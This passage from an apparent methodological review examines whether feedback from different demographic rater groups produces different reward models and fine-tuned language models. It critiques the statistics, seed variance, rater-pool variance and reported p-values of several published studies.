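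Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much raters' characteristics explain in ten datasets of subjective ratings. Together, the recorded characteristics accounted for between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variance. To see what such a share means for a comparison of groups, imagine that it all comes from one division into two equally large groups. If the groups' averages differ by $\delta$ standard deviations (measured within a group), the share of variance explained is

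$$R^2=\frac{\delta^2/4}{1+\delta^2/4},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta=2\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}.$$

The table applies this formula to bell-shaped ratings, with one rating per person. The first row is a hypothetical smaller effect.

| Variance explained | Difference between averages | Chance that a random member of the higher group gives the higher rating | Raters per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
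| 0.25% | 0.10 standard deviations | 53% | about 1,560 |
| 1.4% | 0.24 standard deviations | 57% | about 280 |
| 10.6% | 0.69 standard deviations | 69% | about 34 |

A single characteristic will usually explain less than all of them together, so a study that compares only men and women, for example, should plan for the upper rows of the table. Even in those rows, a few hundred to a couple of thousand people are enough to detect a difference in average ratings.

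These shares are still a poor guide to differences between trained policies. Hu and Collier's regression gives each characteristic one constant effect on ratings, whatever the text. It therefore mostly measures how strict each group is overall, which cancels out in comparisons between texts, and misses differences in which texts each group objects to. Orlikowski and colleagues' models could have learned such differences, because their input included both the text and the rater's profile, but profiles barely improved their predictions for new raters.

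*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* is more positive, concluding from regressions on safety ratings that demographics play "a powerful role" in predicting them. Race and ethnicity had no effect on their own, but they did in combination with gender or with the severity of harm in a conversation. The combination with severity means that groups respond differently to different content, which is closer to a preference. However, regressions with such combinations predicted ratings about as well as those without them, so these effects too are small next to the variation among individuals.

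Demographics do give a small gain in predicting new people's ratings when the data has more raters. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) used the Measuring Hate Speech data, which has 11,143 raters. They split it at random 1,400 times, always testing on new comments and new raters, and trained a simple classifier with and without demographics on each split. Demographics helped most when raters agreed with each other in the training data but not in the test data.

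The measure was AUC, the probability (given here in percent) that a model ranks a randomly chosen "hateful" judgment above a "not hateful" one. In a favourable case, AUC was 64.7 without demographics, 66.0 with real demographics and 64.5 with profiles shuffled among raters. In an unfavourable case with the same type of model, adding demographics made no difference. On the main data split, the largest gain for any trained model was 0.6 points. Gains reached 7.5 points on a smaller dataset, the offensiveness ratings that Orlikowski and colleagues used, but the raters in that test had also appeared in training, so the models could again have been using the profiles to recognise individual raters.

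Cai and Zafarani then looked at pairs of raters who disagreed about the same comment. Real rater profiles helped a model guess which of the two had called it hateful, and shuffled profiles helped less. This shows that the model had learned something true about groups, although the result would be the same if one group were simply stricter about everything.

### Classifiers trained on different groups' judgments

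A reward model normally receives no information about the rater. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) also gave their classifiers no such information, and trained a separate one on each group's judgments of fairness in content moderation.

They recruited 1,000 people through two crowdsourcing platforms and showed each of them 20 pairs of online comments. The comments in a pair differed only in the group of people they mentioned. For example, one comment asked how many Muslims live in someone's town, and the other asked about Lutherans. Raters said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other, and how they thought the average American would answer. This produced 20,000 answers to each question, covering 1,500 pairs.

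The groups' answers differed, but the regression behind this finding treats each person's 20 answers as independent. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1 (an assumption), the design effect is 2.9 and the standard errors should be 1.7 times as large. The difference between white and non-white raters in their guesses about the average American (P = 0.02) would then no longer be significant, but the larger difference between age groups still would be. The true correlation could well be higher, since about 8.5% of raters said that every pair deserved equal treatment, often because they opposed moderation altogether, and almost nobody would do that by chance.

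Classifiers trained only on the new judgments, which covered pairs that Lerner and colleagues had chosen because people disagreed about them, did little better than guessing. To get classifiers that worked, the team added an older set of judgments, most of which recorded only raters' guesses about the average American's view. The classifiers therefore learned what each group thinks other people think. This matters a great deal for age, because raters aged 38 and over differed from younger raters in one direction when they gave their own opinion (an odds ratio of 0.85) and in the opposite direction when they guessed the average American's (1.27).

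For each group, the team trained 20 classifiers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on "unfair" judgments and the accuracy on "not unfair" judgments. Guessing gives 50%. They then compared the 20 scores for one group with the 20 for another using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and so can detect a difference in average, spread or shape. With 20 scores on each side, the gap must be at least 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level.

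All of these scores came from test data that mixed the groups. Scores differed significantly by the raters' gender (P < 0.05), race (P < 0.001) and age (P < 0.001), but not by their politics. Classifiers trained on white raters averaged 64.2%, and those trained on non-white raters 58.3%. Those trained on raters under 38 averaged 62.3%, and those trained on older raters 56.1%. The averages for women and men were only 1.3 points apart, with confidence intervals of ±1.7 and ±1.1 points, so the significant result for gender may reflect a difference in spread.

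If the classifiers had learned each group's particular views, each one should have predicted its own group's judgments best. The next table compares the classifiers on each group's judgments separately.

| Judgments to predict | Trained on the same group | Trained on the other group | Own-group advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.0% | 62.7% | −0.7 points |
| Men | 59.8% | 60.7% | −0.9 points |
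| Non-white raters | 55.6% | 58.4% | −2.8 points |
| White raters | 66.5% | 58.1% | +8.4 points |
| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% | +5.5 points |
| 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% | −3.8 points |

Averaging the two advantages within each comparison removes the effect of one training set being better overall. The result is −0.8 points for gender, +2.8 for race and +0.9 for age. Only race shows much sign of group-specific learning, and white raters' judgments account for all of it. For age, the classifiers trained on younger raters predicted everyone's ratings better.

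Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) had found a similar pattern in *Like trainer, like bot?*, which trained ten classifiers of offensive comments on each gender's labels. Classifiers trained on men's labels caught 46% of the comments that men considered offensive and 42% of those that women did. Those trained on women's labels caught 47% and 43%, respectively. Women also agreed with each other less than men did, which may have made their labels harder to predict. In both studies, a classifier's performance often depended more on whose judgments it had to predict than on whose it had learned from.

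### New splits of the same raters

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests treat the 20 classifiers for a group as 20 independent observations. But the classifiers all used judgments from the same raters, and differed only in how those judgments were randomly divided into 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.

| What changes from one classifier to the next | What a significant difference is evidence for |
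|---|---|
| Only the training seed | These two training sets lead to different classifiers |
| The division of the same judgments | These two collections of judgments do, whichever part is used for training |
| The raters, newly sampled from each group | The two groups do |

Lerner and colleagues' design belongs in the middle row, and even there the p-values are probably too small. Two random selections of 80% of the same data have about 80% of their contents in common, so their classifiers will tend to make similar errors. If the scores have a correlation of $c$, the variance of the average of $K$ classifiers is

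$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{K}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)c\right].$$

With $K=20$ and an assumed correlation of 0.2, this is almost five times what it would be if the classifiers were independent. (The significance tests that Cai and Zafarani ran across their 1,400 divisions have the same weakness.)

A claim about the groups themselves also has to allow for pool variance, the variation between classifiers trained on different samples of raters from the same group. One pool per group is too few to estimate it, but a standard deviation of 2.1 points would be enough to make both the 5.9-point race difference and the 6.2-point age difference non-significant. The standard error of the race difference is about 0.7 points if only the split varies, and would rise to about 3. The minimum detectable effect would be about 8.5 points.

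A standard deviation of 2.1 points is not implausible. In the older judgments, people could label as many pairs as they liked, so a few very active raters may have supplied most of the labels. A group's classifiers could then mainly reflect those few raters' judgments.

The groups' classifiers also differed in two ways unrelated to the raters' views. About two thirds of the raters were white, so the white group probably supplied more training data, and the mixed test data also contained more of its judgments. The team also tuned the training settings separately for each group, so the classifiers for women trained for five passes over the data and those for men for eight. Using equal amounts of data and identical settings would have removed both differences.

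The choice of how much data to collect has the same flaw as the tests. Before recruiting anyone, Lerner and colleagues trained classifiers on ten splits of the older judgments and shrank the dataset until the differences between groups stopped being significant. The differences were still significant with about 1,400 pairs that had at least four judgments each, so the team chose to collect 1,500 pairs with at least ten. But the smallest dataset that gives significant differences depends on the number of splits. With 100 splits instead of ten, far less data would have seemed sufficient, even though more splits add no new ratings.

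The existing judgments would allow a better test. A researcher could randomly reassign the raters to two artificial groups of the original sizes, keeping each person's judgments together, and train classifiers on each group's judgments. Repeating this a few hundred times would show how much the two groups' classifiers differ when membership is random. If the real difference between white and non-white raters exceeded 95% of these artificial differences, that would be evidence that the groups themselves differ, because the artificial differences already include the effect of which people took part.

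## How much reward models and policies vary with the random seed

If only one model is trained for each rater group, variation between training runs can look like a difference between the groups. Researchers have measured this variation mostly for accuracy and benchmark scores, and hardly at all for toxicity, refusals or tone.

### Reward models trained on the same comparisons

The most thorough experiment is in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), though its models are small by current standards. The experiment varied two seeds. The *pretraining seed* sets a language model's initial weights and selects the general text it learns from. The *fine-tuning seed* governs the later training on human judgments. The team pretrained five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each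 version five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

Two of the three tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit post summaries and the other of AI assistant replies. In the third, the models learned from labelled examples to judge whether a summary is faithful to its source.

On new comparisons of the same kind as the training data, the 25 reward models were almost equally good. At the largest size, they predicted people's choices between summaries with 71.4% accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. For assistant replies, the figures were 69.2% and 0.6 points. But the reward models often disagreed when they had to pick the best of several new responses written by a policy. This table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same one:

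| Responses to choose from | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Assistant, same pretraining | Assistant, different pretraining | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 86% | 81% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 75% | 67% | 25% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% | 6% |
| 32 | 50% | 32% | 47% | 35% | 3% |

With 16 summaries and the same pretraining, agreement fell as model size increased, from 70% at the smallest size to 65% at the middle size and 57% at the largest.

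Reward models vary with the random seed because the comparisons do not fully determine a reward model. Suppose the responses that raters chose were usually both longer and more polite than the ones they rejected. One reward model may rely mainly on length and another mainly on politeness. Both predict the raters' choices equally well, but they will score a long, rude response differently. Machine-learning researchers call this *underspecification*.

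RLHF makes such disagreements between reward models more common, because as the policy learns to produce responses its own reward model scores highly, those responses become less like the ones raters compared. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post at intervals during RLHF and measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models' scores. The correlation fell as training went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak.

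This affected how often the policies wrote lists. About 8% of the assistant replies in the human comparisons contained lists. The team ran RLHF with five reward models that differed in pretraining, and for three of them the share of replies with lists rose to roughly half. The other two policies evidently ended up with a different share. If a researcher had picked two of these five policies at random and attributed one to each rater group, there would have been a 60% chance of picking one from each set and wrongly concluding that the groups differ in how much they like lists.

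Other changes happened with every reward model. Policies trained for summary quality wrote much longer summaries, and policies trained for faithfulness wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers. Such changes add little run variance and would affect both groups' policies in much the same way.

### Two groups with identical preferences

Even if two groups of raters had the same preferences, their reward models would disagree. A researcher would normally start both models from the same pretrained network, so the "same pretraining" columns are the relevant baseline. With 16 responses to choose from, two reward models trained on identical comparisons gave the highest score to different ones for 43% of Reddit posts and 45% of assistant prompts. A similar rate of disagreement between two groups' reward models would therefore not be evidence that the groups differ. The true baseline is probably higher,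 because raters with the same preferences don't always make the same choices.

These percentages can't be converted into a figure for run variance. The two best responses out of 16 may be almost equally good, and preferring one to the other doesn't necessarily affect how often a policy refuses a request. Disagreements that go in different directions on different prompts also tend to cancel when averaged over many prompts, although a consistent leaning, like the one towards lists, does not.

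Using one pretrained network for both rater groups prevents the pretraining seed from creating a difference between them, but the size of the group difference may be specific to that network.

Fine-tuning seeds affect RLHF at two stages, reward model training and policy training. If a researcher trains one reward model per group and repeats only the policy stage ten times, each group's ten policies share the quirks of one reward model. Treating them as independent runs is pseudo-replication, because each independent run needs its own reward model.

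Averaging the scores of several reward models might reduce this noise with less compute. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, and a larger one to judge whether the chosen summary was better than one from the starting policy. It was better 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an average of five that shared their pretraining, and 90.0% with an average of five pretrained separately. These figures measure quality and don't show whether averaging makes a policy's behaviour more repeatable.

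Later work also found large differences between reward models trained on the same data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models with a shared foundation but separately trained output layers. Their scores for the same response had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about 2. This is a lot of disagreement, because under the Bradley–Terry rule a gap of 2 between two responses means an 88% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred.

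Some of this variance may be harmless, however, because the team calculated it from one response per prompt. It therefore includes any constant that a reward model adds to all its scores for a prompt, which cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared. The variance of the difference between two responses' scores would be more informative. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this problem by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

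### From the reward model to the policy

A reward model's accuracy is the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy alone does not determine how far a policy moves in training, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed. The policy also needs a reward model that gives clearly different scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. The team measures this with the *reward variance*, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. (It has nothing to do with run variance.)

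In the simplest case, a policy gives one response with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$, and the reward model scores them $d$ apart. The reward variance is then

$$p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

If $d=1$, it is 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely, but only 0.001 when one of them appears once in a thousand samples. The policy rarely samples that response, so training provides little feedback about it.

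Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training, so it is ten times higher if $V$ is a thousand times smaller. It holds however accurate the reward model is.

An experiment on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, used a high-quality reward model to stand in for human preferences. One of the reward models used for training ranked every pair correctly but gave all responses similar scores. It improved the policy's true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models with more widely spaced scores. After one pass over the training prompts, the increase in the reward used for training had a correlation of 0.98 with reward variance and −0.76 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. But these correlations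 come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but ineffective, so the negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is generally harmful. An inaccurate reward model can also make the policy worse if training continues for long enough.

The level of agreement within a rater group can therefore affect the policy. In the earlier example, 65% of one group and 75% of another preferred the same response, which gave reward gaps of 0.62 and 1.10. If the starting policy is equally likely to produce either response, the reward variance is about three times as large for the second group, so the policy trained on its preferences could change faster. By contrast, picking the best of several responses would give the same result for both groups, because it depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses.

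Razin and colleagues rescaled their reward models so that the scores had comparable ranges. In a study of rater groups, the same rescaling could remove some of the difference between a united group and a divided one. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the researcher counts the strength of a group's preference as part of the effect.

Transmission also depends on the starting policy. If two groups disagree strongly about swearing but the policy almost never swears, their disagreement will have little effect on training. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four publicly available reward models, and the most effective reward model depended on the language model. Researchers therefore have to measure the transmission factor $t$ from the earlier approximation for each combination of starting model and training method, and $t$ may also differ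 between behaviours.

Training on opinions shows a similar dependence. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on datasets in which between 0% and 100% of the answers came from one group's majority. On questions that the training data covered, the models' answers were more lopsided than the data. Supervised fine-tuning and sequences of methods that ended in DPO exaggerated the imbalance more than sequences that ended in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. On other questions, the models' answers shifted in the same direction but by less.

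The starting model also had a strong influence. If a model already leaned towards one party, DPO on balanced data left most of that leaning in place, whereas a second round of supervised fine-tuning could remove it. This study had no individual raters, and every training answer was a group's majority view. Real groups are more divided and agree on many questions, so the amount of exaggeration may be different for them.

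### Measured variation between runs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing training recipes before checking how much the seed mattered. When they trained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with three seeds, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their test. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had found, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

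They describe the variation from training as roughly twice the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points for a test of this size. The ratio depends on which measures of spread are compared. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points. The standard deviation between runs, 4.4 points, is then about 2.5 times the standard error, and the variance between runs is more than six times the sampling variance.

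The three scores look more like two normal runs and one partial failure than ordinary scatter. The low-scoring model did not give its answer in the requested format on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. The runs differed much less in their reasoning. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

Training by reinforcement learning can be more consistent. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to solve programming problems, using automatic tests as the reward. They ran each of three versions of the reward with three seeds. At 32 billion parameters, models trained on lenient tests and models trained on strict ones solved almost the same share of problems (61.7% and 61.6%). But on hard problems, 17.3% of programs from the lenient-test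 models exceeded the time or memory limit, compared with 8.7% from the strict-test models. Three seeds were plenty to detect a difference that large. Policies trained on different rater groups' feedback could likewise have equal overall scores and still behave differently.

*MAPES* (2026) reports results for preference fine-tuning with DPO, using three seeds on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.2 to 1.1 points on most benchmarks and 1.6 to 3.4 points on two others, but scores on those two move in steps of about 1.6 or 1.7 points, which suggests that each has only about 60 questions. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares two preference-training methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. One beat the other by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points with three different seeds, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for each method's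 score if the two vary equally and independently.

The final column of the next table gives the minimum detectable effect for a study with one model per group, assuming that seeds are the only source of noise and that the standard deviation across seeds is known exactly. This effect is $2.8\times\sqrt2$, or about 4, times that standard deviation.

| Source | Outcome | Standard deviation between seeds | Minimum detectable effect |
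|---|---|---|---|
| *MAPES* | Most benchmarks after DPO | 0.2–1.1 points | 1–4.5 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | Problems solved, 32 billion parameters | up to about 0.5 points | up to 2 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | Problems solved, 7 billion parameters | 0.7–1.0 points | 3–4 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | Types of failure on hard problems, 32 billion parameters | 0.7–3.3 points | 3–13 points |
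| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 4.4 points | 17 points |

The types of failure probably vary more partly because they cover only the hard problems, and a smaller test gives noisier percentages.

All these standard deviations come from only three runs per setting. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half to more than six times the estimate. For the Greek models, it is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Ten runs would narrow the interval to about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Researchers can also narrow it by combining estimates from similar settings. However, if training occasionally fails, the scores will not follow a bell curve, and three runs can easily miss these failures.

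Noise between runs can be as large as the effect of a deliberate change to the training data. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) reports experiments in which two models, each with at most half a billion parameters, learned from several sources of preferences in turn. Changing the order of the sources made about as much difference as retraining in the same order.

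### Toxicity, refusals and opinions

There appears to be no published estimate of how much toxicity, refusals or tone vary between seeds after preference fine-tuning. The closest evidence on safety comes from ordinary fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) gives the highest and lowest harmfulness scores among five models fine-tuned in the same way on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. Its toxicity results for GPT-4o-mini come from a single model evaluated five times, so they measure the randomness in that model's answers but not the variation between training runs.

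Liu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, alone or followed by DPO, gave the most predictable control over which group's opinions a model's answers matched. Predictability here refers to how the answers follow the mix of opinions in the training data, so the finding does not estimate variance between runs.

The DPO figures of 0.2 to 1.1 points are a reasonable first guess for an outcome averaged over many prompts. The programming results are less suitable because those experiments used automatic tests instead of a learned reward model, and training a reward model would add another source of variation. The 4.4 points from the Greek models should not be treated as typical of preference fine-tuning, but similar failures could happen there too. Before comparing two groups' policies, researchers should check that each policy still answers in the expected format.

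A standard deviation in percentage points also depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose that changing the seed shifts the log-odds of a refusal with a standard deviation of 0.2. The refusal rate will then have a standard deviation of about 5 points if the model refuses about half of the test prompts, but only about 0.4 points if it refuses 2%. For rare behaviours such as toxic replies, it is therefore better to transfer estimates on the log-odds scale, and even then only between similar behaviours.

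None of these measurements include pool variance, because every repeated run used the same training data.

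## Language models trained on feedback from different gender, political and ethnic groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on feedback from different gender, political and ethnic groups. This appears to be the most direct published test of whether rater groups change a trained model's behaviour. Models trained on women's feedback were less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on feedback from liberal or white raters scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on feedback from conservative or Black raters. The differences were 3.5 to 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. However, each group supplied only one pool of raters, and the p-values given for the models seem to come from the analysis of the human ratings.

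### Ratings from 1,095 people

The team recruited 563 people in the United States, 525 in Germany and seven who did not state their country. Each person rated five chatbot responses on a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", for five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness (whether the response identifies and considers the user's emotions), sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 5,475 ratings of each quality, covering 1,761 different responses with about 3.1 raters each.

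All the prompts concerned gender, and many were provocative. Wizard-Vicuna-7B, an open model without safety training, generated the responses. It answered either normally or under one of four instructions, such as answering as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Raters in Germany saw translations.

Collecting only five ratings per person is efficient. With an assumed intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, compared with almost 36 in DICES-350, where each person rated 350 conversations.

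Ali and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each demographic characteristic shifts the log-odds of a higher rating, accounting for the other characteristics and for differences between individual raters and responses. The table shows the three results they then studied in trained models. The fourth column illustrates each odds ratio with an example in which 40% of the comparison group (women, liberals or white raters) give a rating above some point on the scale.

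| Raters and quality | Log-odds | Odds ratio | Share instead of 40% | Standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, toxicity | −0.197 | 0.82 | 35% | −0.11 | 0.002 |
| Conservatives, emotional awareness | 0.240 | 1.27 | 46% | 0.13 | 0.010 |
| Black raters, emotional awareness | 0.362 | 1.44 | 49% | 0.20 | 0.001 |

The team words these odds ratios as percentages, for instance that men rated responses "18% less toxic". The 18% is a reduction in the odds of a higher toxicity rating, which in the example means 35% instead of 40%. (The abstract also gives 27.9% for conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness, but that figure belongs to sensitivity. The correct one is 27.1%.)

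Dividing log-odds by $\pi/\sqrt3\approx1.81$ converts them into standard deviations, because this is the standard deviation of the random variation that this kind of regression assumes. The difference between men and women is then about a tenth of a standard deviation. It would be smaller if the standard deviation also included variation between raters and between responses.

These three results are a selection from the regressions' 70 demographic coefficients, 14 for each of the five qualities. Seven of the 70 were significant at the 5% level, and about 3.5 would be expected by chance if no groups differed. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so a p-value has to be below 0.0007, and none of the three clearly passes. The gender and ethnicity results pass the milder Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the significant results, but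 the politics result does not.

Selection for significance also affects the comparison of models, because the models were trained on the same people's ratings. If a pool of conservatives happened to be unusual, its ratings were more likely to differ significantly from the liberals' ratings, and models were then trained on them. The models therefore do not provide an independent check on the difference in ratings, which this selection tends to exaggerate.

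### How the ratings became comparisons

In each comparison, the two groups contributed the same number of ratings to training. This avoids a problem in the study by Lerner and colleagues, where one group probably supplied more data than the other. All participants rated responses from the same set.

DPO needs pairs of responses, but the participants had rated responses one at a time, so Ali and colleagues made pairs by treating the better-rated response as chosen and the worse-rated one as rejected. They do not state whether the same person had to rate both responses in a pair.

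If the two responses in each training pair answer the same prompt, as DPO normally requires, nearly all the pairs must combine ratings by different people. Each prompt had at most five responses, one for each way of instructing the chatbot. The five randomly drawn responses that each person rated form ten possible pairs, and each pair has at most a 4 in 1,760 chance of sharing a prompt. Across all 1,095 people, the expected number of same-prompt pairs rated by one person is therefore at most about 25.

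When a pair combines ratings from two members of the same group, the group's average leniency still cancels, but differences in leniency between the two raters remain as noise. Two groups with the same average preferences could therefore produce different models because one group's members vary more in leniency, which makes its training data noisier.

The smaller groups also provided very little data. The 138 Black participants gave 690 ratings of emotional awareness, or about 0.4 per response. Even if every prompt had all five responses in the study, these ratings would form only about 540 pairs in total that share a prompt, before removing ties. The 510 men gave 2,550 toxicity ratings, which could form more than ten times as many pairs. There were 208 conservatives, including those who called themselves "rather conservative". *Data Curation for Pluralistic Alignment*, a workshop paper by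 Ali, Kocak and colleagues about the same participants, names demographic imbalance as one of the main difficulties.

The groups supplied equal numbers of ratings but could still differ in other ways. The regression comparing Black and white raters adjusted for age, country and politics. The team describes no matching on these characteristics for the training data, so differences between the models could partly reflect them. The three comparisons also draw on the same 1,095 people, so their results are not independent. For example, one white liberal woman's ratings could appear in three of the six training sets.

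### Differences between the trained models

The team fine-tuned seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all "uncensored" or otherwise altered to reduce refusals. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole network. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, then scored the models' responses. Toxicity scores could take any value from 0 to 1, while emotional awareness scores were either 0 or 1.

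| Models compared | Outcome | Difference | Compared with the effect of training on everyone's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 59% |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 55% |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 | 14% |

A difference of 0.049 in emotional awareness means that GPT-4o-mini classified about five more responses per hundred as emotionally aware. The toxicity difference is a change in the average score, so it does not mean that 3.5% fewer responses were toxic.

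The final column compares these differences with the overall effect of training. Training on all participants' ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by 0.083 over the models without fine-tuning. Using white instead of Black raters apparently changed the score by more than half that amount, even though each group supplied only about an eighth as many ratings as all participants combined. An effect this large is possible with so little data, but it is a reason to check the statistics closely.

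### P-values that match the human ratings

Ali and colleagues also tested whether the models differed on the quality they had not been trained on. They found no significant differences and concluded that the effects of rater groups are specific to one quality. The next table compares the models' six p-values with those for the same groups and qualities in the regressions on human ratings.

| Groups | Quality | p for human ratings | p for trained models |
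|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Women and men | Emotional awareness | 0.858 | 0.860 |
| Liberals and conservatives | Toxicity | 0.497 | 0.500 |
| White and Black raters | Toxicity | 0.884 | 0.880 |

All six p-values match once those for the ratings are rounded to the same precision as those for the models. Two different analyses would be very unlikely to agree this closely by chance. For politics and ethnicity, the differences between groups even run in opposite directions in the ratings and the models. Most likely, a reporting error put the ratings' p-values next to the effects on the models.

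Another p-value in the study looks wrong. Models trained on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.044 more than models trained on binary ratings (p = 0.0141), and by 0.017 more than models trained on three-point ratings (p = 0.0140). The team calls the second advantage marginal, which suggests its p-value should have been 0.140.

If the models' p-values are wrong, the differences between the models could still be significant, but only with standard errors below about 0.025 for politics, 0.023 for ethnicity and 0.018 for gender. The study's other comparisons between differently trained models give some idea of which standard errors are realistic. The binary-scale result implies a standard error of 0.018. Models trained on toxicity ratings alone beat models trained on both qualities by 0.084 (p = 0.022), which implies a standard error of 0.037. At 0.018, the effects for politics and ethnicity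 would be significant and the effect for gender would be borderline. At 0.037, none would be significant. The confidence intervals in the paper's figure of group effects and the results for each architecture in the team's public repository are therefore better evidence than the printed p-values.

### Higher ratings but lower-scoring models

Conservative and Black raters gave responses higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their feedback scored lower on it. A group's average rating does not predict the direction of the effect, because a tendency to rate all responses higher cancels out when responses are compared with each other.

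For the same reason, the gender result is not evidence that the models learned a difference in values, even though its direction seems natural. Women rated responses as more toxic, and models trained on their ratings were less toxic.

The models could differ for other reasons. Ties at the top of the scale may leave a lenient group with fewer useful pairs. A group whose members disagree more would also provide noisier data. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The values for the political groups fit this explanation (0.39 for liberals and 0.33 for conservatives), but those for the ethnic groups don't (0.35 for white raters and 0.44 for Black raters). These figures are imprecise, since with random assignment only about 100 responses would have had ratings from two or more Black participants.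 Agreement about emotional awareness could also follow a different pattern.

If noisy data had weakened training in general, it should have affected toxicity too. Across all participants, training on ratings of emotional awareness also reduced toxicity by about 0.146. So if the liberal model had merely learned more from its data than the conservative one, it should also have been less toxic, by roughly 0.09. The team reports no significant difference in toxicity but gives only a p-value, which is one of the six that match those for the human ratings.

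Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness more like liberal and white raters do. It might then give a lower score to a model trained on Black raters' feedback, even if Black raters consider that model's responses more emotionally aware. Asking new raters from each group to compare the two models' responses would test this directly. Without such a test, the results do not support the team's claim that "subgroup value preferences are reliably encoded in fine-tuned models".

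### Seven architectures and one rater pool

Ali and colleagues combined the results for the seven architectures in a random-effects meta-analysis, a method developed for combining separate medical trials. Each architecture's result gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2+\tau_{\text{arch}}^2},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the uncertainty of that result and $\tau_{\text{arch}}^2$ is the estimated variance of the true effect between architectures. The method assumes that the results have independent errors.

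Here they do not, because all seven liberal models learned from the same liberals and all seven conservative models from the same conservatives. The measured difference for architecture $i$ can be written as

$$\hat\theta_i=\Delta+p+h_i+e_i.$$

$\Delta$ is the average difference that rater groups would cause over many pools, $p$ is the part due to the particular people recruited, $h_i$ is specific to the architecture, and $e_i$ is noise from training and evaluation. Averaging over architectures reduces $h_i$ and $e_i$ but leaves $p$ unchanged. Because $p$ is the same for all architectures, it also cannot be estimated from the spread between them.

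The team reports no repeated seeds, so each architecture seems to have had one training run per dataset. This is less serious than having only one pool, because chance variation between runs differs across architectures and so adds to the spread that the meta-analysis measures.

Suppose that the printed p-values are correct after all. Dividing each effect by the z-value that corresponds to its p-value then gives its standard error, as in $0.049/2.58=0.019$. From there it is possible to calculate how much variation between rater pools would raise the p-value above 0.05. For politics, the total standard error would have to exceed $0.049/1.96=0.025$, so the omitted standard deviation is

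$$\sqrt{0.025^2-0.019^2}\approx0.016.$$

| Comparison | Effect | Implied standard error | Minimum detectable effect | Omitted pool standard deviation that removes significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
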